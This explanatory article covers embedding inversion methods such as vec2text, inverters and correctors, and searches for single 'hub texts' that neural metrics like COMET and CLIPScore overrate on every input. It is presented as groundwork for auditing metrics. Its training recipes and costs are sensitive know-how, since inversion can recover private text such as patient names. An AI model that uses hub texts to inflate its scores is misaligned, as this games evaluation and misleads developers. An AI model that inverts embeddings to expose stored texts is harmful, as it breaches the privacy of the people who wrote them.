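# Turning sentence embeddings back into text, and searching for texts that neural metrics overrate

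## Embeddings, inversion models and neural metrics

Developers of translation and captioning systems cannot have people read every output, so they rely on automatic metrics, programs that score each output's quality. Many current metrics are neural metrics, trained networks that turn a text into a list of numbers, called its embedding, and compute the score from embeddings alone. Anyone who audits such a metric needs to know whether a single text could score well on every input while answering none of them. Deguchi, Chousa and Sakai found such a text for the translation metric COMET in *Hacking Neural Evaluation Metrics with Single Hub Text* (2025), and more of them for CLIP, a model that matches captions with images, in *One Single Hub Text Breaks CLIP* (2026).

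### Texts as vectors

Language models process text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. An encoder is a neural network that maps a sequence of tokens, or an image, to a vector of fixed length, called an embedding. *CLIPScore* (Hessel, Holtzman and colleagues, 2021) uses a version of CLIP that has a vocabulary of about 49,000 tokens and outputs 512 numbers, whether the text is one word or a long sentence. Training makes the vectors of related items point in similar directions.

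The usual measure of "similar direction" is cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between two vectors:

cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (‖a‖ ‖b‖)

The numerator multiplies the vectors entry by entry and adds up the results, and the denominator is the product of their lengths. For a = (3, 4) and b = (4, 3), the numerator is 3×4 + 4×3 = 24, both vectors have length 5, and the cosine is 24/25 = 0.96. Doubling a to (6, 8) leaves the cosine at 0.96, because the cosine depends only on direction. The vector (4, −3) is at right angles to a, so their cosine is 0. The maximum is 1, for two vectors that point the same way.

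An outsider with black-box access to an encoder can only feed it inputs and read its outputs. White-box access also gives the network's weights and its gradients, which show how the output would shift if any number inside the network changed slightly. Deguchi and colleagues use "black box" for a method that needs the inputs and their embeddings, but a person who submits captions to a scoring service and gets back only a score has less information than that.

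### From a vector back to a text

Inversion runs the encoder backwards. Given an encoder f and a target vector v, the task is to find the text whose embedding comes closest to v:

x* = argmax over all texts x of cos(f(x), v)

where "argmax" stands for the x that makes the expression largest. An exact match need not exist. There are only finitely many texts up to a given length, while vectors fill a continuous space, so a vector picked at random will almost never be the embedding of any text at all. The best one can hope for is a near miss.

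Embedding every possible text and keeping the best would take too long. With a vocabulary of 49,000 tokens, there are about 2.4 billion texts of two tokens. Hessel and colleagues could score roughly 4,000 image–caption pairs a minute on one consumer graphics card. At that rate, scoring every two-token text would take over a year, and scoring every three-token text would take about 56,000 years. For a caption of 20 tokens, there are around 10^94 candidates. Faster hardware barely helps, because each further token multiplies the work by 49,000. Deguchi and colleagues describe the search over texts as NP-hard, meaning it is at least as hard as a large class of problems for which nobody knows an algorithm that stays fast as the problem grows.

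Images are easier to search for than text because pixels can be changed gradually. With white-box access, one can start from any picture and repeatedly take a small step in the direction that raises the score, which is called gradient ascent (or gradient descent, when the aim is to lower a number). Text can't be changed in such small steps, since no token lies halfway between "cat" and "car", and swapping one for the other may move the embedding a long way.

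An inversion model, or inverter, is a text generator that takes an embedding as input and produces the text it probably came from, instead of searching for that text. It approximates the encoder's inverse function, which nobody can write down for a non-linear encoder. It can be trained on any monolingual corpus, which is a collection of sentences in one language without translations or quality ratings. Running each sentence through the encoder produces an embedding, and the pair of embedding and sentence is a training example. This requires the encoder's outputs but not its weights.

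### Scoring a translation: BLEU, chrF and COMET

Older translation metrics use no embeddings. They compare the characters or words of a translation with those of a reference, a translation of the same sentence by a human. BLEU, the standard metric for some two decades, counts n-grams, which are runs of n consecutive words. Stap (2025), in *Analyzing and Improving Cross-lingual Knowledge Transfer for Machine Translation*, gives the definition:

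BLEU = BP · exp(Σ wₙ log pₙ), with n running from 1 to 4

Here pₙ is the share of the translation's n-grams that also occur in the reference, the weights wₙ are normally ¼ each, and BP is a penalty for translations that are too short. To stop a system from gaining by repetition, a clipping rule counts each n-gram at most as many times as it occurs in the reference. If the translation is "the the the the" and the reference is "the cat sat on the mat", "the" counts only twice and p₁ is 2/4. The pair "the the" does not occur in the reference, so p₂ is 0, which makes the whole score 0.

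The metric chrF, short for character n-gram F-score, similarly compares short character sequences. It combines the share of the translation's sequences that appear in the reference with the share of the reference's sequences that appear in the translation. "Translation" and "translations" count as different words in BLEU but share nearly all their character sequences in chrF.

A text with nothing in common with the reference cannot score well on either metric. A good translation in different words also scores badly, which is why the field moved towards neural metrics. In *COMET*, Rei, Stewart and colleagues (2020) compared metrics on pairs of translations that people had already ranked, taken from a 2019 evaluation campaign. Each metric's score was the number of pairs it ranked as people had, minus the number it did not, divided by the total. For English to German, BLEU scored 0.248, chrF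 0.321 and a version of COMET trained on detailed error annotations 0.398. This means that BLEU ordered about 62% of the pairs correctly, chrF 66% and COMET 70%, where random guessing would get 50%. For single sentences, the gain is smaller than the reputation of neural metrics might suggest.

COMET works from three texts: the source sentence s, the translation under test h (for "hypothesis") and the reference r. One encoder, pretrained on text in many languages, processes each of them separately. It produces a vector for every token at each of its layers. COMET mixes the layers with learned weights and then averages over the tokens, which leaves a single embedding per text. From the three embeddings it builds one long vector:

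x = [h; r; h⊙s; h⊙r; |h−s|; |h−r|]

Semicolons mean that the parts are placed end to end, ⊙ means entry-by-entry multiplication, and the bars mean the absolute value of each entry. With toy embeddings h = (1, 2), s = (2, 2) and r = (1, 3), the six parts are (1, 2), (1, 3), (2, 4), (1, 6), (1, 0) and (0, 1), so x has twelve entries. The products and differences make it easy for the next stage to detect where the translation differs from the source or the reference.

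That next stage is a feed-forward network, a stack of layers that outputs one number. Rei and colleagues trained the whole model to minimise the squared difference between this number and a human quality score. In one version, the score was based on how much editing a person needed to repair the translation, and in another, on a weighted count of errors. The source embedding s appears in x only in combination with h. When Rei and colleagues added s on its own to the editing-based version, results improved in just 8 of 18 language pairs, and the average gain in those pairs was 0.0009 on their agreement measure. Their explanation is that the encoder aligns different languages poorly, so the reference carries most of the useful information.

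The same paper describes a second design, which ranks translations and has no feed-forward network. It computes the distance d from h to the source s and to the reference r, takes the harmonic mean m = 2·d(r,h)·d(s,h) / (d(r,h) + d(s,h)), and reports 1/(1 + m). This version agreed with human rankings even more often on English to German, at 0.427. But an untranslated copy of the source sentence has d(s,h) = 0, so m = 0 and it gets a perfect score of 1, however far it is from the reference.

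In both designs, the translation affects the score only through its embedding. Deguchi and colleagues express the 2022 version of COMET that they tested as a function of only three vectors. Two translations with the same embedding must therefore get the same score, even if their wording is very different. There is also little reason to trust the feed-forward network on unusual embeddings, because it was trained on human-rated output from translation systems, which hardly constrains its output for embeddings unlike any in that data.

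### Scoring a caption: CLIPScore

CLIP consists of two encoders, one for text and one for images, whose embeddings share a single space. Its training data were 400 million images with their captions from the web, and training raised the cosine for pairs that belong together and lowered it for mismatched ones. Hessel and colleagues turned the model into a caption metric without any further training. With c for the embedding of the caption and v for that of the image,

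CLIPScore(c, v) = 2.5 × max(cos(c, v), 0)

A cosine of 0.3 gives a score of 0.75, and any negative cosine gives 0. The score for a test set is the average over all caption–image pairs. Computing it requires no human ratings or reference captions.

The factor 2.5 makes the scores easier to read. Hessel and colleagues never observed a negative cosine, and most values lay between about 0 and 0.4, so multiplying by 2.5 spreads the scores over a range from 0 to 1. A caption can still score above 1 if its cosine exceeds 0.4, and the formula allows scores up to 2.5. With this version of CLIP, a score above 1 means that the metric rates the caption as a better fit for its image than it generally rates real captions. The factor suits only the version for which Hessel and colleagues chose it. When Deguchi and colleagues scored the same human captions of everyday photographs with two versions of CLIP,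 the averages were 0.759 and 0.639, so scores from different versions are not comparable.

CLIPScore works well on ordinary photographs. In one collection of expert ratings, its rank correlation with human judgement was 51.2 (on a scale to 100), against 30.8 for the four-word version of BLEU, even though BLEU used reference captions and CLIPScore did not. CLIPScore did worse on news photographs because their captions are full of names and occasions that no one could identify from the picture. It gave the higher score to the caption people preferred in 65% of cases, against 91% for BLEU. Hessel and colleagues also offer a variant that uses references, RefCLIPScore, which is the harmonic mean of CLIPScore and the highest cosine between the caption's embedding and that of any reference caption.

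An auditor can also score a suspicious translation with chrF, which compares it with the reference character by character. But a caption and an image, as Deguchi and colleagues point out, have no characters in common to compare, so an auditor can check a caption this way only if someone has written reference captions.

### Hubness

For geometric reasons, we can expect some vectors to be close to a great many others, a phenomenon that Radovanović, Nanopoulos and Ivanović (2010) studied as hubness in *Hubs in Space*. Given a set of points and a measure of distance, the k-occurrence of a point x, written Nₖ(x), is the number of other points that have x among their k nearest neighbours. Each point has exactly k nearest neighbours, so the average of Nₖ is always k, but how evenly the counts are distributed varies. A hub is a point whose count is far above k.

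In a space with more dimensions, a single point can be the nearest neighbour of more points. Suppose one point is at the centre and the others are one unit away from it, in both directions along every axis. The outer points are at least 1.41 units from each other but only 1 unit from the centre, so the centre is the nearest neighbour of them all. There are four outer points in two dimensions and 1,024 in 512 dimensions.

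Random data behave in a similar way. Radovanović and colleagues drew 10,000 points uniformly at random and counted how often each point appeared on the other points' lists of five nearest neighbours. They then measured the skewness of these counts, which is 0 for a symmetric distribution and grows with the length of the upper tail. The skewness was 0.12 in 3 dimensions, 1.54 in 20 and 5.45 in 100. For points from a normal distribution, it reached 19.21 in 100 dimensions, where the most frequent neighbours appeared on several hundred lists instead of the expected five.

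The hubs were the points nearest the average of the data. In 3 dimensions, a point's distance from the average had almost no relation to its count (a correlation of −0.02 for the uniform points), but in 100 dimensions the correlation was −0.87. This happens because distances become more alike as dimensions are added. *Prediction Hubs are Context-Informed Frequent Tokens in LLMs* (Nielsen, Macocco and Baroni, 2025) illustrates this with 10,000 distances between random points in 300 dimensions: most are around 25 and none is below 20. When all points are about equally far away, one slightly closer to the average has an advantage on nearly every list. Radovanović and colleagues proved that, for normally distributed data, this advantage eventually grows with the dimension, so hubs result from the dimension rather than from chance in a particular sample.

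Real data usually vary in fewer independent ways than their vectors have entries, and across 50 real data sets hubness followed that smaller number more closely than the length of the vectors. With cosine similarity, which CLIPScore uses, hubness also depends on how the points are spread around the origin. Radovanović and colleagues found no hubs when they used cosine distance on normally distributed points, because such points spread evenly in all directions around the origin and no direction is more central than another. They did find hubs on uniform data, where all entries were positive and the points lay to one side of the origin. It therefore matters whether a given encoder's embeddings favour some directions, which has to be measured.

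Sentence embeddings show hubness, though not on every collection of texts. In *Hubness Reduction Improves Sentence-BERT Semantic Spaces*, Nielsen and Hansen (2023) tested four widely available sentence encoders. The skewness of the counts was between 6.6 and 11.5 on newsgroup messages, but below 2 on short news items. With one encoder they trained themselves, ten of the messages with more than 100 occurrences were empty or contained only spaces. This suggests that a text without content is close to everything, but the result may be partly an artefact, because the collection held 268 such messages. If the encoder gives them all the same embedding, they are each other's nearest neighbours, and a fixed rule for breaking ties could put the same ten on all their lists.

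A hub is not always a fault, either. When a language model predicts the next word, a few very common tokens rank near the top in almost every context, and Nielsen and colleagues found that these predictions were right more often than the others. The same pattern is harmful in a quality metric, because a text that suits every input equally well cannot be a good answer to most of them.

Hubness does not automatically break a metric. The hubs that Radovanović and colleagues describe are points already in the data. Someone attacking a metric can look for a hub embedding anywhere in the space, but must then find a hub text, a string of tokens whose embedding is close enough to it. For COMET, the geometry only suggests a weakness, because its feed-forward network computes a learned function rather than a distance. The link is direct for CLIPScore because the score is a cosine. A caption whose embedding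 is close in direction to those of most images will score well on most images.

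## Training a model to turn an embedding into text

After someone finds the embedding that a metric scores highest, an inversion model can turn it into text. Most methods for training such a model come from privacy research, which studies whether someone who steals a database of embeddings can recover the original texts.

### Training pairs from plain text

The encoder f turns a sentence x into an embedding f(x), and the inverter is trained to output x when given f(x). Training therefore needs no translations or ratings. The encoder's weights are frozen, so a sentence always gets the same embedding.

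For their attack on COMET, Deguchi and colleagues took only the Japanese sentences from JParaCrawl, a collection of English–Japanese translation pairs, and only the German sentences from a similar English–German collection. Computing the embedding for each training text is cheap even when the encoder is a paid service. In *Text Embeddings Reveal (Almost) As Much As Text*, Morris, Kuleshov and colleagues (2023) put the price of embedding 5 million texts of 70 tokens each at $35.

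The inverter is trained only on embeddings of real sentences, but a hub embedding found by optimisation usually does not belong to any sentence. This limits the method for auditing metrics, because the inverter has to handle inputs unlike its training data. The Japanese inverter still produced a fluent sentence from such an embedding, but fluency shows only that the model has learned Japanese. To check whether the sentence is close to the target, one can embed it and compare the two embeddings.

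### One training step

Morris and colleagues call their method vec2text, and most later inverters follow its design. The text generator is T5-base, a pretrained language model with about 220 million weights. One half of it processes an input sequence, and the other half, the decoder, generates an output sequence token by token. T5 expects one vector per input token, but an embedding is a single vector. A small two-layer network bridges the gap:

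EmbToSeq(e) = W₂ σ(W₁ e)

Here e is the embedding, W₁ and W₂ are learned weight matrices, and σ is a simple non-linear function. The result is one long vector, which is split into 16 pieces. Each piece is the size of a T5 token vector and is called a pseudo-token because it takes the place of an input token.

GTR-base, a freely available encoder for text search, produces embeddings with 768 entries. T5-base also uses 768 numbers per token, so the long vector needs 16 × 768 = 12,288 entries. W₁ is therefore a 768 × 768 matrix and W₂ a 12,288 × 768 matrix, and together they add about 10 million weights to the model. For an encoder with 1,536 outputs, such as OpenAI's text-embedding-3-small, W₁ grows to 1,536 × 1,536 and W₂ to 12,288 × 1,536, but T5 still receives 16 pseudo-tokens of 768 numbers. Elaasar and Lopes (2026), in *How Much Do Modern Embeddings Reveal?*, adapted vec2text to two commercial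 encoders this way. They only had to change the size of the projection and the code that calls the services.

The pseudo-tokens hold no more information than the embedding, since the network computes them only from the embedding. They spread that information over several positions, which suits a model built for sequences. In preliminary experiments, Morris and colleagues saw diminishing returns from using more than 16 pseudo-tokens.

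The decoder then predicts the original sentence from the pseudo-tokens. At each position it sees the correct preceding tokens and gives a probability to every token in its vocabulary. Training minimises the negative log-likelihood of the sentence:

L(θ) = −Σᵢ log p(wᵢ | w₁, …, wᵢ₋₁, f(x); θ)

In this formula, wᵢ is the i-th token of x, and θ is all the weights of T5 and the projection. Suppose a sentence has three tokens and the model gives them probabilities of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.8. The probability of the whole sentence is their product, 0.1, and the loss is −ln 0.1 ≈ 2.3. If the model gave every token a probability of 1, the loss would be 0. For each batch of sentences (128 in vec2text, 640 for Elaasar and Lopes), an optimiser shifts θ slightly to lower the loss. No gradient passes through f, so black-box access to the encoder is enough.

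After training, the decoder is no longer given the correct preceding tokens, so it continues from its own output. It can take the most probable token at each step, or it can sample tokens according to their probabilities to produce many different candidate texts from one embedding.

The loss depends on the probability the model gives the original wording, not on how close its output is to the original in the embedding space. It therefore penalises a model that favours a near-perfect paraphrase as heavily as one that favours nonsense, if both give the original sentence the same probability. When the embedding leaves a detail open, the model gets the lowest loss by favouring whatever is common in its training corpus. Both properties affect the errors inverters make.

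### From bags of words to whole sentences

Early attacks tried to recover the words in a sentence but not their order. Song and Raghunathan (2020), in *Information Leakage in Embedding Models*, recovered such an unordered collection, called a bag of words. One version of their black-box attack uses a simple network that outputs a separate probability for each word in the vocabulary and keeps the words above a threshold. Another uses a recurrent network that outputs words one at a time but is trained without regard to their order. They reported high precision (most of the predicted words were in the sentence) and high recall (most of the sentence's words were predicted).

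A bag of words doesn't record word order. Li, Xu and Song (2023), in *Sentence Embedding Leaks More Information than You Expect*, give the example of "Alice likes Bob", which has the same words as "Bob likes Alice". They also found that the words these attacks recovered from newer encoders were mostly stop words, such as "the" and "to". Their own attack, the first to generate whole sentences, trains the language model GPT-2 with the same kind of loss as vec2text, but the embedding takes up only one position, before the sentence's first token. A single linear layer adjusts the embedding's size if necessary.

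Li and colleagues tested five encoders on everyday chat (PersonaChat) and Wikipedia sentences (QNLI). As a control for the chat sentences, they gave a GPT-2 model each sentence's first token and the conversation so far, but no embedding. It recovered 23% of the words, while the inverters recovered 60% to 72%. Most of what the inverters recovered must therefore have come from the embedding rather than from predicting likely chat text.

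Two years later, Tragoudaras, Aslanidis and colleagues (2025) repeated the experiments in *Information Leakage of Sentence Embeddings via Generative Embedding Inversion Attacks*. The GPT-2 inverter's scores were mostly within one or two points of the originals, but the older attacks did much better than Li and colleagues had reported. On the chat data, the recurrent network's F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was between 50 and 57 instead of 36 to 41. The GPT-2 inverter scored between 53 and 63. On Wikipedia sentences, the recurrent network beat the GPT-2 inverter for all five encoders.

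Generating sentences still has an advantage over predicting a bag of words, but F1 can hide it because "the" counts as much as a surname. In the repeat experiments, the GPT-2 inverter recovered between 26% and 51% of the named entities (names of people, places and the like) in the chat data, and between 12% and 17% of those in the Wikipedia sentences. The bag-of-words attacks never recovered more than 3%.

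### How far one pass gets

Morris and colleagues compared these methods with their own on Wikipedia passages of 32 tokens. Measured against the original passages, the bag-of-words attack had a BLEU score of 0.3 out of 100, and a GPT-2 decoder had 1.0. The T5 inverter reached 31.9 in a single pass but didn't reproduce any passage exactly. It differs from the GPT-2 decoder in several ways, including the kind of model and the number of positions for the embedding, so the comparison does not show which difference accounts for the gain.

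One of their examples shows the typical errors. The original sentence introduces Nabo Gass, a German painter and glass artist born in Ebingen on 25 August 1954. The inverter's first guess got his name, the month and the country right but replaced other details with plausible ones. It gave his birth date as 11 August 1974 and his birthplace as Erlangen, a better-known town with a similar name, and called him simply "an artist".

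Generating more candidates from the same model helps only a little. Morris and colleagues used beam search, which keeps several promising continuations at every step, and picked the result whose embedding was closest to the target. This raised BLEU to 34.5 and exact matches to 1%. Picking the closest of several random samples gave a BLEU of 25.3, which is worse than taking the most probable token each time. *Text Embedding Inversion Security for Multilingual Language Models* (2024) repeated the single-pass test on 500 passages and reported a somewhat lower BLEU of 27.2, with 0.4% exact matches.

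The embedding contains the details that the first guess misses. With its corrector, a second model that revises the first guess, vec2text recovers 92% of the passages exactly from the same embeddings. The first guess falls short because the inverter generates it without checking its embedding.

A search against a metric needs text whose embedding is close to the target, and nobody needs to recover an original. The T5 inverter's outputs had an average cosine of 0.91 with their targets, compared with 0.70 for the bags of words. How close 0.91 is depends on the encoder. *Text Embedding Inversion Security for Multilingual Language Models* used a multilingual encoder and reports average cosines between 0.89 and 0.92 for outputs that were in the wrong language and shared hardly any wording with the original. An auditor should therefore find out what cosine the encoder gives unrelated texts before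 treating 0.9 as a success.

### Choosing the corpus

The training corpora in this line of work differ widely in size and content:

| Corpus | Amount of text | Encoders | Used by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | 5 million passages of up to 32 tokens | GTR-base | Morris and colleagues |
| MS MARCO (passages from the web) | 8.8 million passages of up to 128 tokens | GTR-base, text-embedding-3-small, mistral-embed | Elaasar and Lopes |
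| JParaCrawl, Japanese half | 1,000,000 sentences | COMET's encoder | Deguchi and colleagues |
| CommonCrawl, German half | 2,399,123 sentences | COMET's encoder | Deguchi and colleagues |
| MSCOCO (captions of everyday photographs) | the captions in the training set | ten CLIP-type models | Deguchi and colleagues |

The sizes are weak evidence of how much training text an inverter needs, since the encoders, languages and text lengths also differ. Domain has a clearer effect. Morris and colleagues tested their Wikipedia inverter on clinical notes, which were also cut to 32 tokens and embedded with the same encoder. BLEU for a single pass fell from 31.9 to 4.9, and average cosine similarity fell from 0.91 to 0.78. The notes contained invented patient names, and the inverter recovered 11% of them in full.

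Li and colleagues saw a similar problem even when the training and test sentences came from the same collection. Their inverter recovered a smaller share of the names in Wikipedia sentences than in chat, which contains far fewer distinct names. Given the embedding of a question about the population of Fresno, it missed the name in seven of ten attempts, usually producing a question about the population of "the city" instead.

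Formulaic text is easier to recover. Elaasar and Lopes compared five kinds of text, each 60 to 80 characters long. With text-embedding-3-small and up to five rounds of correction, they recovered 47.4% of health-related requests exactly, but only 14.4% of Wikipedia passages and 9.8% of code snippets. They suggest that stock phrases such as "What are the symptoms of" may explain the high figure, though they did not test this. They also ran no control without the embedding, so it is unclear how much of the success comes from the inverter's familiarity with such phrases.

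Longer texts are harder to recover because the embedding stays the same size. For an older OpenAI encoder with 1,536 outputs, Morris and colleagues trained one inverter on MS MARCO passages of up to 32 tokens and another on passages of up to 128. In a single pass, the short passages scored 26.2 BLEU and the longer ones, which averaged 81 tokens, scored 17.0. On other collections, scores ranged from 36.2 for questions of about 16 tokens to around 5 for news and scientific texts of about 128. Length doesn't account for all of the variation, since tweets averaging 24 tokens scored 13.2, less than MS MARCO passages three times as long.

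For an audit, these results favour training the inverter on a corpus that resembles the answers the metric normally scores. An inverter trained on photo captions would reconstruct clinical notes poorly, but that doesn't matter when the goal is to find an overrated caption. The drawback is that the inverter will propose texts like those it was trained on. Deguchi and colleagues' final hub texts, which look nothing like captions or ordinary sentences, come from a later search that replaces tokens one by one.

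### Encoders for many languages

COMET's encoder covers many languages, so an inverter may not produce text in the original's language. *Text Embedding Inversion Security for Multilingual Language Models* examined this with multilingual-e5-base, another multilingual encoder, and inverters for English, French, German and Spanish. An inverter trained on one language tended to produce text in that language, whatever the language of the original. For example, the German inverter received the embedding of an English sentence in which Trump asks the acting FBI director, Andrew McCabe, about his 2016 vote. It returned "trump einmal fragte damals fbi director andrew mccabe während seiner 2016-vote", which is half German, has English word order and uses "während" ("during") where the original has "about".

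BLEU gives such a result a low score because it only counts matching words. Single-pass scores across languages were between 2.7 and 4.5. Translating the output back into the language of the original raised most scores, but they stayed low. For French sentences inverted by the English model, translation raised the score of the corrected output from 4.6 to 12.4.

With GTR-base, which was trained mainly on English, the output was instead mostly in the language of the original text. This may be because an English encoder represents foreign words by their spelling, while a multilingual encoder places a sentence near its translations and so loses information about which language it was in.

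Anyone who wants Japanese text from COMET's encoder should therefore train on Japanese sentences, and the text generator must be able to write Japanese. The original T5 can't produce Japanese script. Deguchi and colleagues used mT5-base, a version of T5 for about a hundred languages, for all their inverters.

In the first pass, before correction, an inverter trained on several languages can do about as well as one trained on a single language. *Text Embedding Inversion Security for Multilingual Language Models* compared inverters trained on 3 to 5 million sentences in one language with an inverter trained on 1.25 million sentences in each of four languages. The multilingual inverter's first-pass BLEU score was higher for Spanish (27.1 against 23.2) and French (19.8 against 18.6), about equal for German (13.7 against 13.3) and slightly lower for English (10.8 against 11.6). After correction,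 the single-language inverters scored higher in all four languages. Each figure comes from one training run and 500 test sentences, so differences of about a point may be due to chance.

English did worst, even though it had the most training text. The other three languages may have been easier because their sentences were translated from English, and translations tend to be plainer than original writing. To test this, the researchers translated the English test sentences into Spanish and back, but the mixed model did even worse on these sentences.

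Another possible explanation is that length is measured in tokens. With a limit of 64 tokens, the English test sentences averaged 38 tokens, while the Spanish ones averaged 63 and so nearly always filled the limit. T5 apparently splits Spanish words into more pieces, so 32 tokens hold less content in Spanish than in English, and the inverter has less to recover. This could affect any comparison between languages at a fixed number of tokens.

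Results for Finnish and Hungarian were much weaker. With a different encoder, an mT5 generator and a million texts per language, single-pass BLEU was 7.7 and 6.7, and the average cosine was about 0.7. Deguchi and colleagues also had a million sentences for Japanese, so an inverter trained on them may be rough too, though the different encoder and language mean these figures can't be taken as a measure of its quality.

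### What training costs

Elaasar and Lopes give the most detailed account of the cost. They trained three inverters, each with two passes over the 8.8 million MS MARCO passages, on five graphics cards with 48 GB of memory each:

| Encoder | Embedding size | Passages per second | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|
| GTR-base | 768 | 1,206 | about 4 hours |
| text-embedding-3-small | 1,536 | 372 | about 13 hours |
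| mistral-embed | 1,024 | 324 | about 15 hours |

Elaasar and Lopes ran GTR-base on their own machine, but the other two encoders are commercial services that they had to call over the internet. Outages occasionally stalled training for ten minutes or more. The larger embedding was not the slowest, which suggests that network access matters more than size, although they did not measure the two separately. The three inverters together took about 161 GPU-hours (one GPU-hour is one card running for an hour).

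Other projects needed more compute because they made more passes over their data. Morris and colleagues made 100 passes, and their slowest model took about two days to train on four GPUs. The multilingual experiments also used 100 passes. Their slowest model took about eight days, and the whole project used around 25,000 GPU-hours. An auditor who needs one inverter for one encoder can expect to use an amount of compute closer to that of Elaasar and Lopes. Their correctors took considerably longer to train than their inverters, at 28 to 48 hours each on the same five GPUs.

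## Correcting the first guess by embedding it again

Anyone who can query the encoder can embed the inverter's first guess and compare the result with the target embedding. The corrector in Morris and colleagues' vec2text uses this comparison to write a better guess, and can repeat the process many times.

### How a correction works

One round of correction has four steps:

1. Embed the current guess x⁽ᵗ⁾ with the encoder f.
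2. Subtract the result from the target embedding e.
3. Give the corrector the target embedding, the guess's embedding, the difference between them and the guess itself.
4. Let the corrector generate a complete new text, x⁽ᵗ⁺¹⁾, which becomes the next guess.

In The Gradient article *Do text embeddings perfectly encode text?*, Morris calls the two embeddings "where we want to go" and "where we are right now". The corrector is another T5-base model. Three separate small networks, built like the one in the inverter, each turn one of the three vectors into 16 pseudo-tokens. The tokens of the guess come after these in the input, so a 32-token guess gives an input of 3 × 16 + 32 = 80 positions.

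To make training data for the corrector, the inverter guesses every text in the corpus and the encoder embeds each guess. The corrector then learns to output the original text, with the same loss as the inverter. Elaasar and Lopes stored all the guesses before they trained their correctors, and the guesses took up about 192 GB for one encoder.

The corrector is trained only on first guesses, but in use it also has to revise its own revisions. Morris and colleagues think this works because the first guesses vary widely in quality. The average cosine similarity between first guesses and the target was 0.924, and some were much closer, so a good later guess resembles some of the guesses used in training.

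The probability of a revision depends on which guess came before it:

p(x⁽ᵗ⁺¹⁾ | e) = Σ p(x⁽ᵗ⁾ | e) · p(x⁽ᵗ⁺¹⁾ | e, x⁽ᵗ⁾, f(x⁽ᵗ⁾)), summed over all texts x⁽ᵗ⁾

The inverter gives the probability of each first guess, p(x⁽⁰⁾ | e). Suppose it could make only two guesses, with probabilities 0.7 and 0.3, and the corrector would turn them into the right text with probabilities 0.5 and 0.1, respectively. The probability of having the right text after one correction is then 0.7 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.38.

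The sum covers every possible text, so it can't be computed in practice. The approximation that needs the least computation is greedy correction, which keeps a single guess per round. Morris and colleagues also used a beam search over whole texts, which keeps b guesses per round. The corrector proposes b revisions of each guess, and the search then removes duplicates, embeds the remaining candidates and keeps the b whose embeddings are closest to the target. This search ranks finished texts by the closeness that inversion is meant to maximise, whereas ordinary beam search ranks unfinished sentences by their probability.

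The search needs many more queries. With b = 8, the encoder has to embed up to 64 candidates per round, or 3,200 over 50 rounds.

### Four rounds on one sentence

The sentence about the painter Nabo Gass shows what the corrections change. Round 1 is the inverter's first guess, and the other three are corrections:

| Round | Cosine with target | Date of birth | Birthplace | Description |
|---|---|---|---|---|
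| 1 | 0.85 | 11 August 1974 | Erlangen | an artist |
| 2 | 0.99 | 18 August 1954 | Egeland | a German painter and glass artist |
| 3 | 0.99 | 25 August 1954 | Ebingen | a German painter and glass artist |
| 4 | 1.00 | 25 August, 1954 | Ebingen | a German painter and glass artist |

The first correction raises the cosine the most, from 0.85 to 0.99. It fixes the year and the description but leaves the day and the birthplace wrong. The next correction fixes both, but the cosine stays at 0.99 to two decimals. The only remaining error is a missing comma after "August", which the last correction restores.

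### The results of 2023

Morris and colleagues tested vec2text on GTR-base and on text-embedding-ada-002, an OpenAI encoder of the time. These are the percentages of passages it recovered exactly:

| Encoder and text | Inverter only | 1 correction | 20 corrections | 50 corrections | 50 with beam search |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GTR-base, Wikipedia, 32 tokens | 0.0 | 0.0 | 40.2 | 40.6 | 92.0 |
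| ada-002, web passages, up to 32 tokens | 0.0 | 5.2 | 15.0 | 14.8 | 60.9 |
| ada-002, web passages, 81 tokens on average | 0.6 | 1.4 | 3.2 | 3.4 | 8.0 |

Greedy correction had stopped improving by round 20. Beam search then more than doubled the exact matches in every setting, so the embedding can still hold unused information when a greedy run stalls.

The drop from 92% to 8% reflects changes in the encoder and the corpus as well as in length. The two ada-002 rows are a fairer comparison, and between them the rate fell from 60.9% to 8.0%. Some of this drop is expected, because a longer text offers more chances for error. If every token had the same independent chance of being right, 60.9% for 32 tokens would imply just under 30% for 81 tokens. The actual 8% means accuracy per token fell too. The longer passages still kept most of their wording, with a BLEU score of 55.0.

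On clinical notes, vec2text recovered 89% of the full names, compared with 11% for the inverter alone, but it reproduced only 26% of the notes exactly. Medical terms such as "posterior" and "hypoxic" were harder to recover than common words such as "arrived", and names were sometimes slightly wrong, such as "Arpson" for "Arntson". The inverter and the corrector were both trained on Wikipedia, so correction recovered much of the accuracy lost in the change of domain.

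### What the corrector needs

To find out whether the gain came from the encoder's feedback or just from a second chance to edit, Morris and colleagues trained a corrector that received the target embedding and the text of its guess, but not the guess's embedding. Its edits soon stopped helping, and after 50 greedy rounds it had recovered 4.2% of the passages exactly, compared with 52.0% for the normal corrector.

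The starting text hardly mattered. After 20 rounds, the corrector had recovered 51.6% of the passages when it started from the inverter's guess, 50.0% from random tokens, 49.8% from the word "the" repeated 32 times, and 52.0% from an unrelated sentence about a motorcycle. The inverter is still needed to produce the training guesses, but a poor first guess is no reason to give up on an embedding. All the targets in this test were embeddings of real sentences, so it does not show that the starting text matters as little for a vector that is not the embedding of any sentence.

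Feedback can only help if different texts have different embeddings, because no method could tell which of two texts with the same embedding was the original. Morris and colleagues saw no such collisions, and embeddings have enough room to avoid them. According to The Gradient, 768 numbers at 32-bit precision take up 24,576 bits, while a text of 32 tokens needs only about 500 bits, even with a vocabulary of 49,000. But an encoder could still give two texts the same embedding by discarding wording that its task does not require.

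How much wording survives depends on how the encoder works. In *Understanding and Mitigating the Threat of Vec2Text to Dense Retrieval Systems*, Zhuang, Koopman and colleagues (2024) trained several search encoders on the same data and attacked each one with vec2text. The attack recovered 50.0% of passages exactly when the encoder took its embedding from one special token at the start of the text, and 57.9% when it averaged over all tokens, although the two encoders were equally good at search. COMET also averages over tokens, which suggests its embeddings keep a good deal of the wording, but Zhuang and colleagues did not test this. In the same study, using an encoder with 256 outputs instead of 768 cut exact matches from 43.0% to 5.9%.

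### Repeating the experiments

Zhuang and colleagues found two mistakes in the original set-up. Just over half of the validation passages (50.7%) were also in the training data, which could have inflated the results. Without the duplicates, the published model's exact matches fell only from 94.4% to 92.2%, so it had not simply memorised the passages. The original code also left out the last layer of GTR-base, so the embeddings it inverted were not the ones a search engine would store. With the correct embeddings and half as much training, they recovered 90.1% of the passages.

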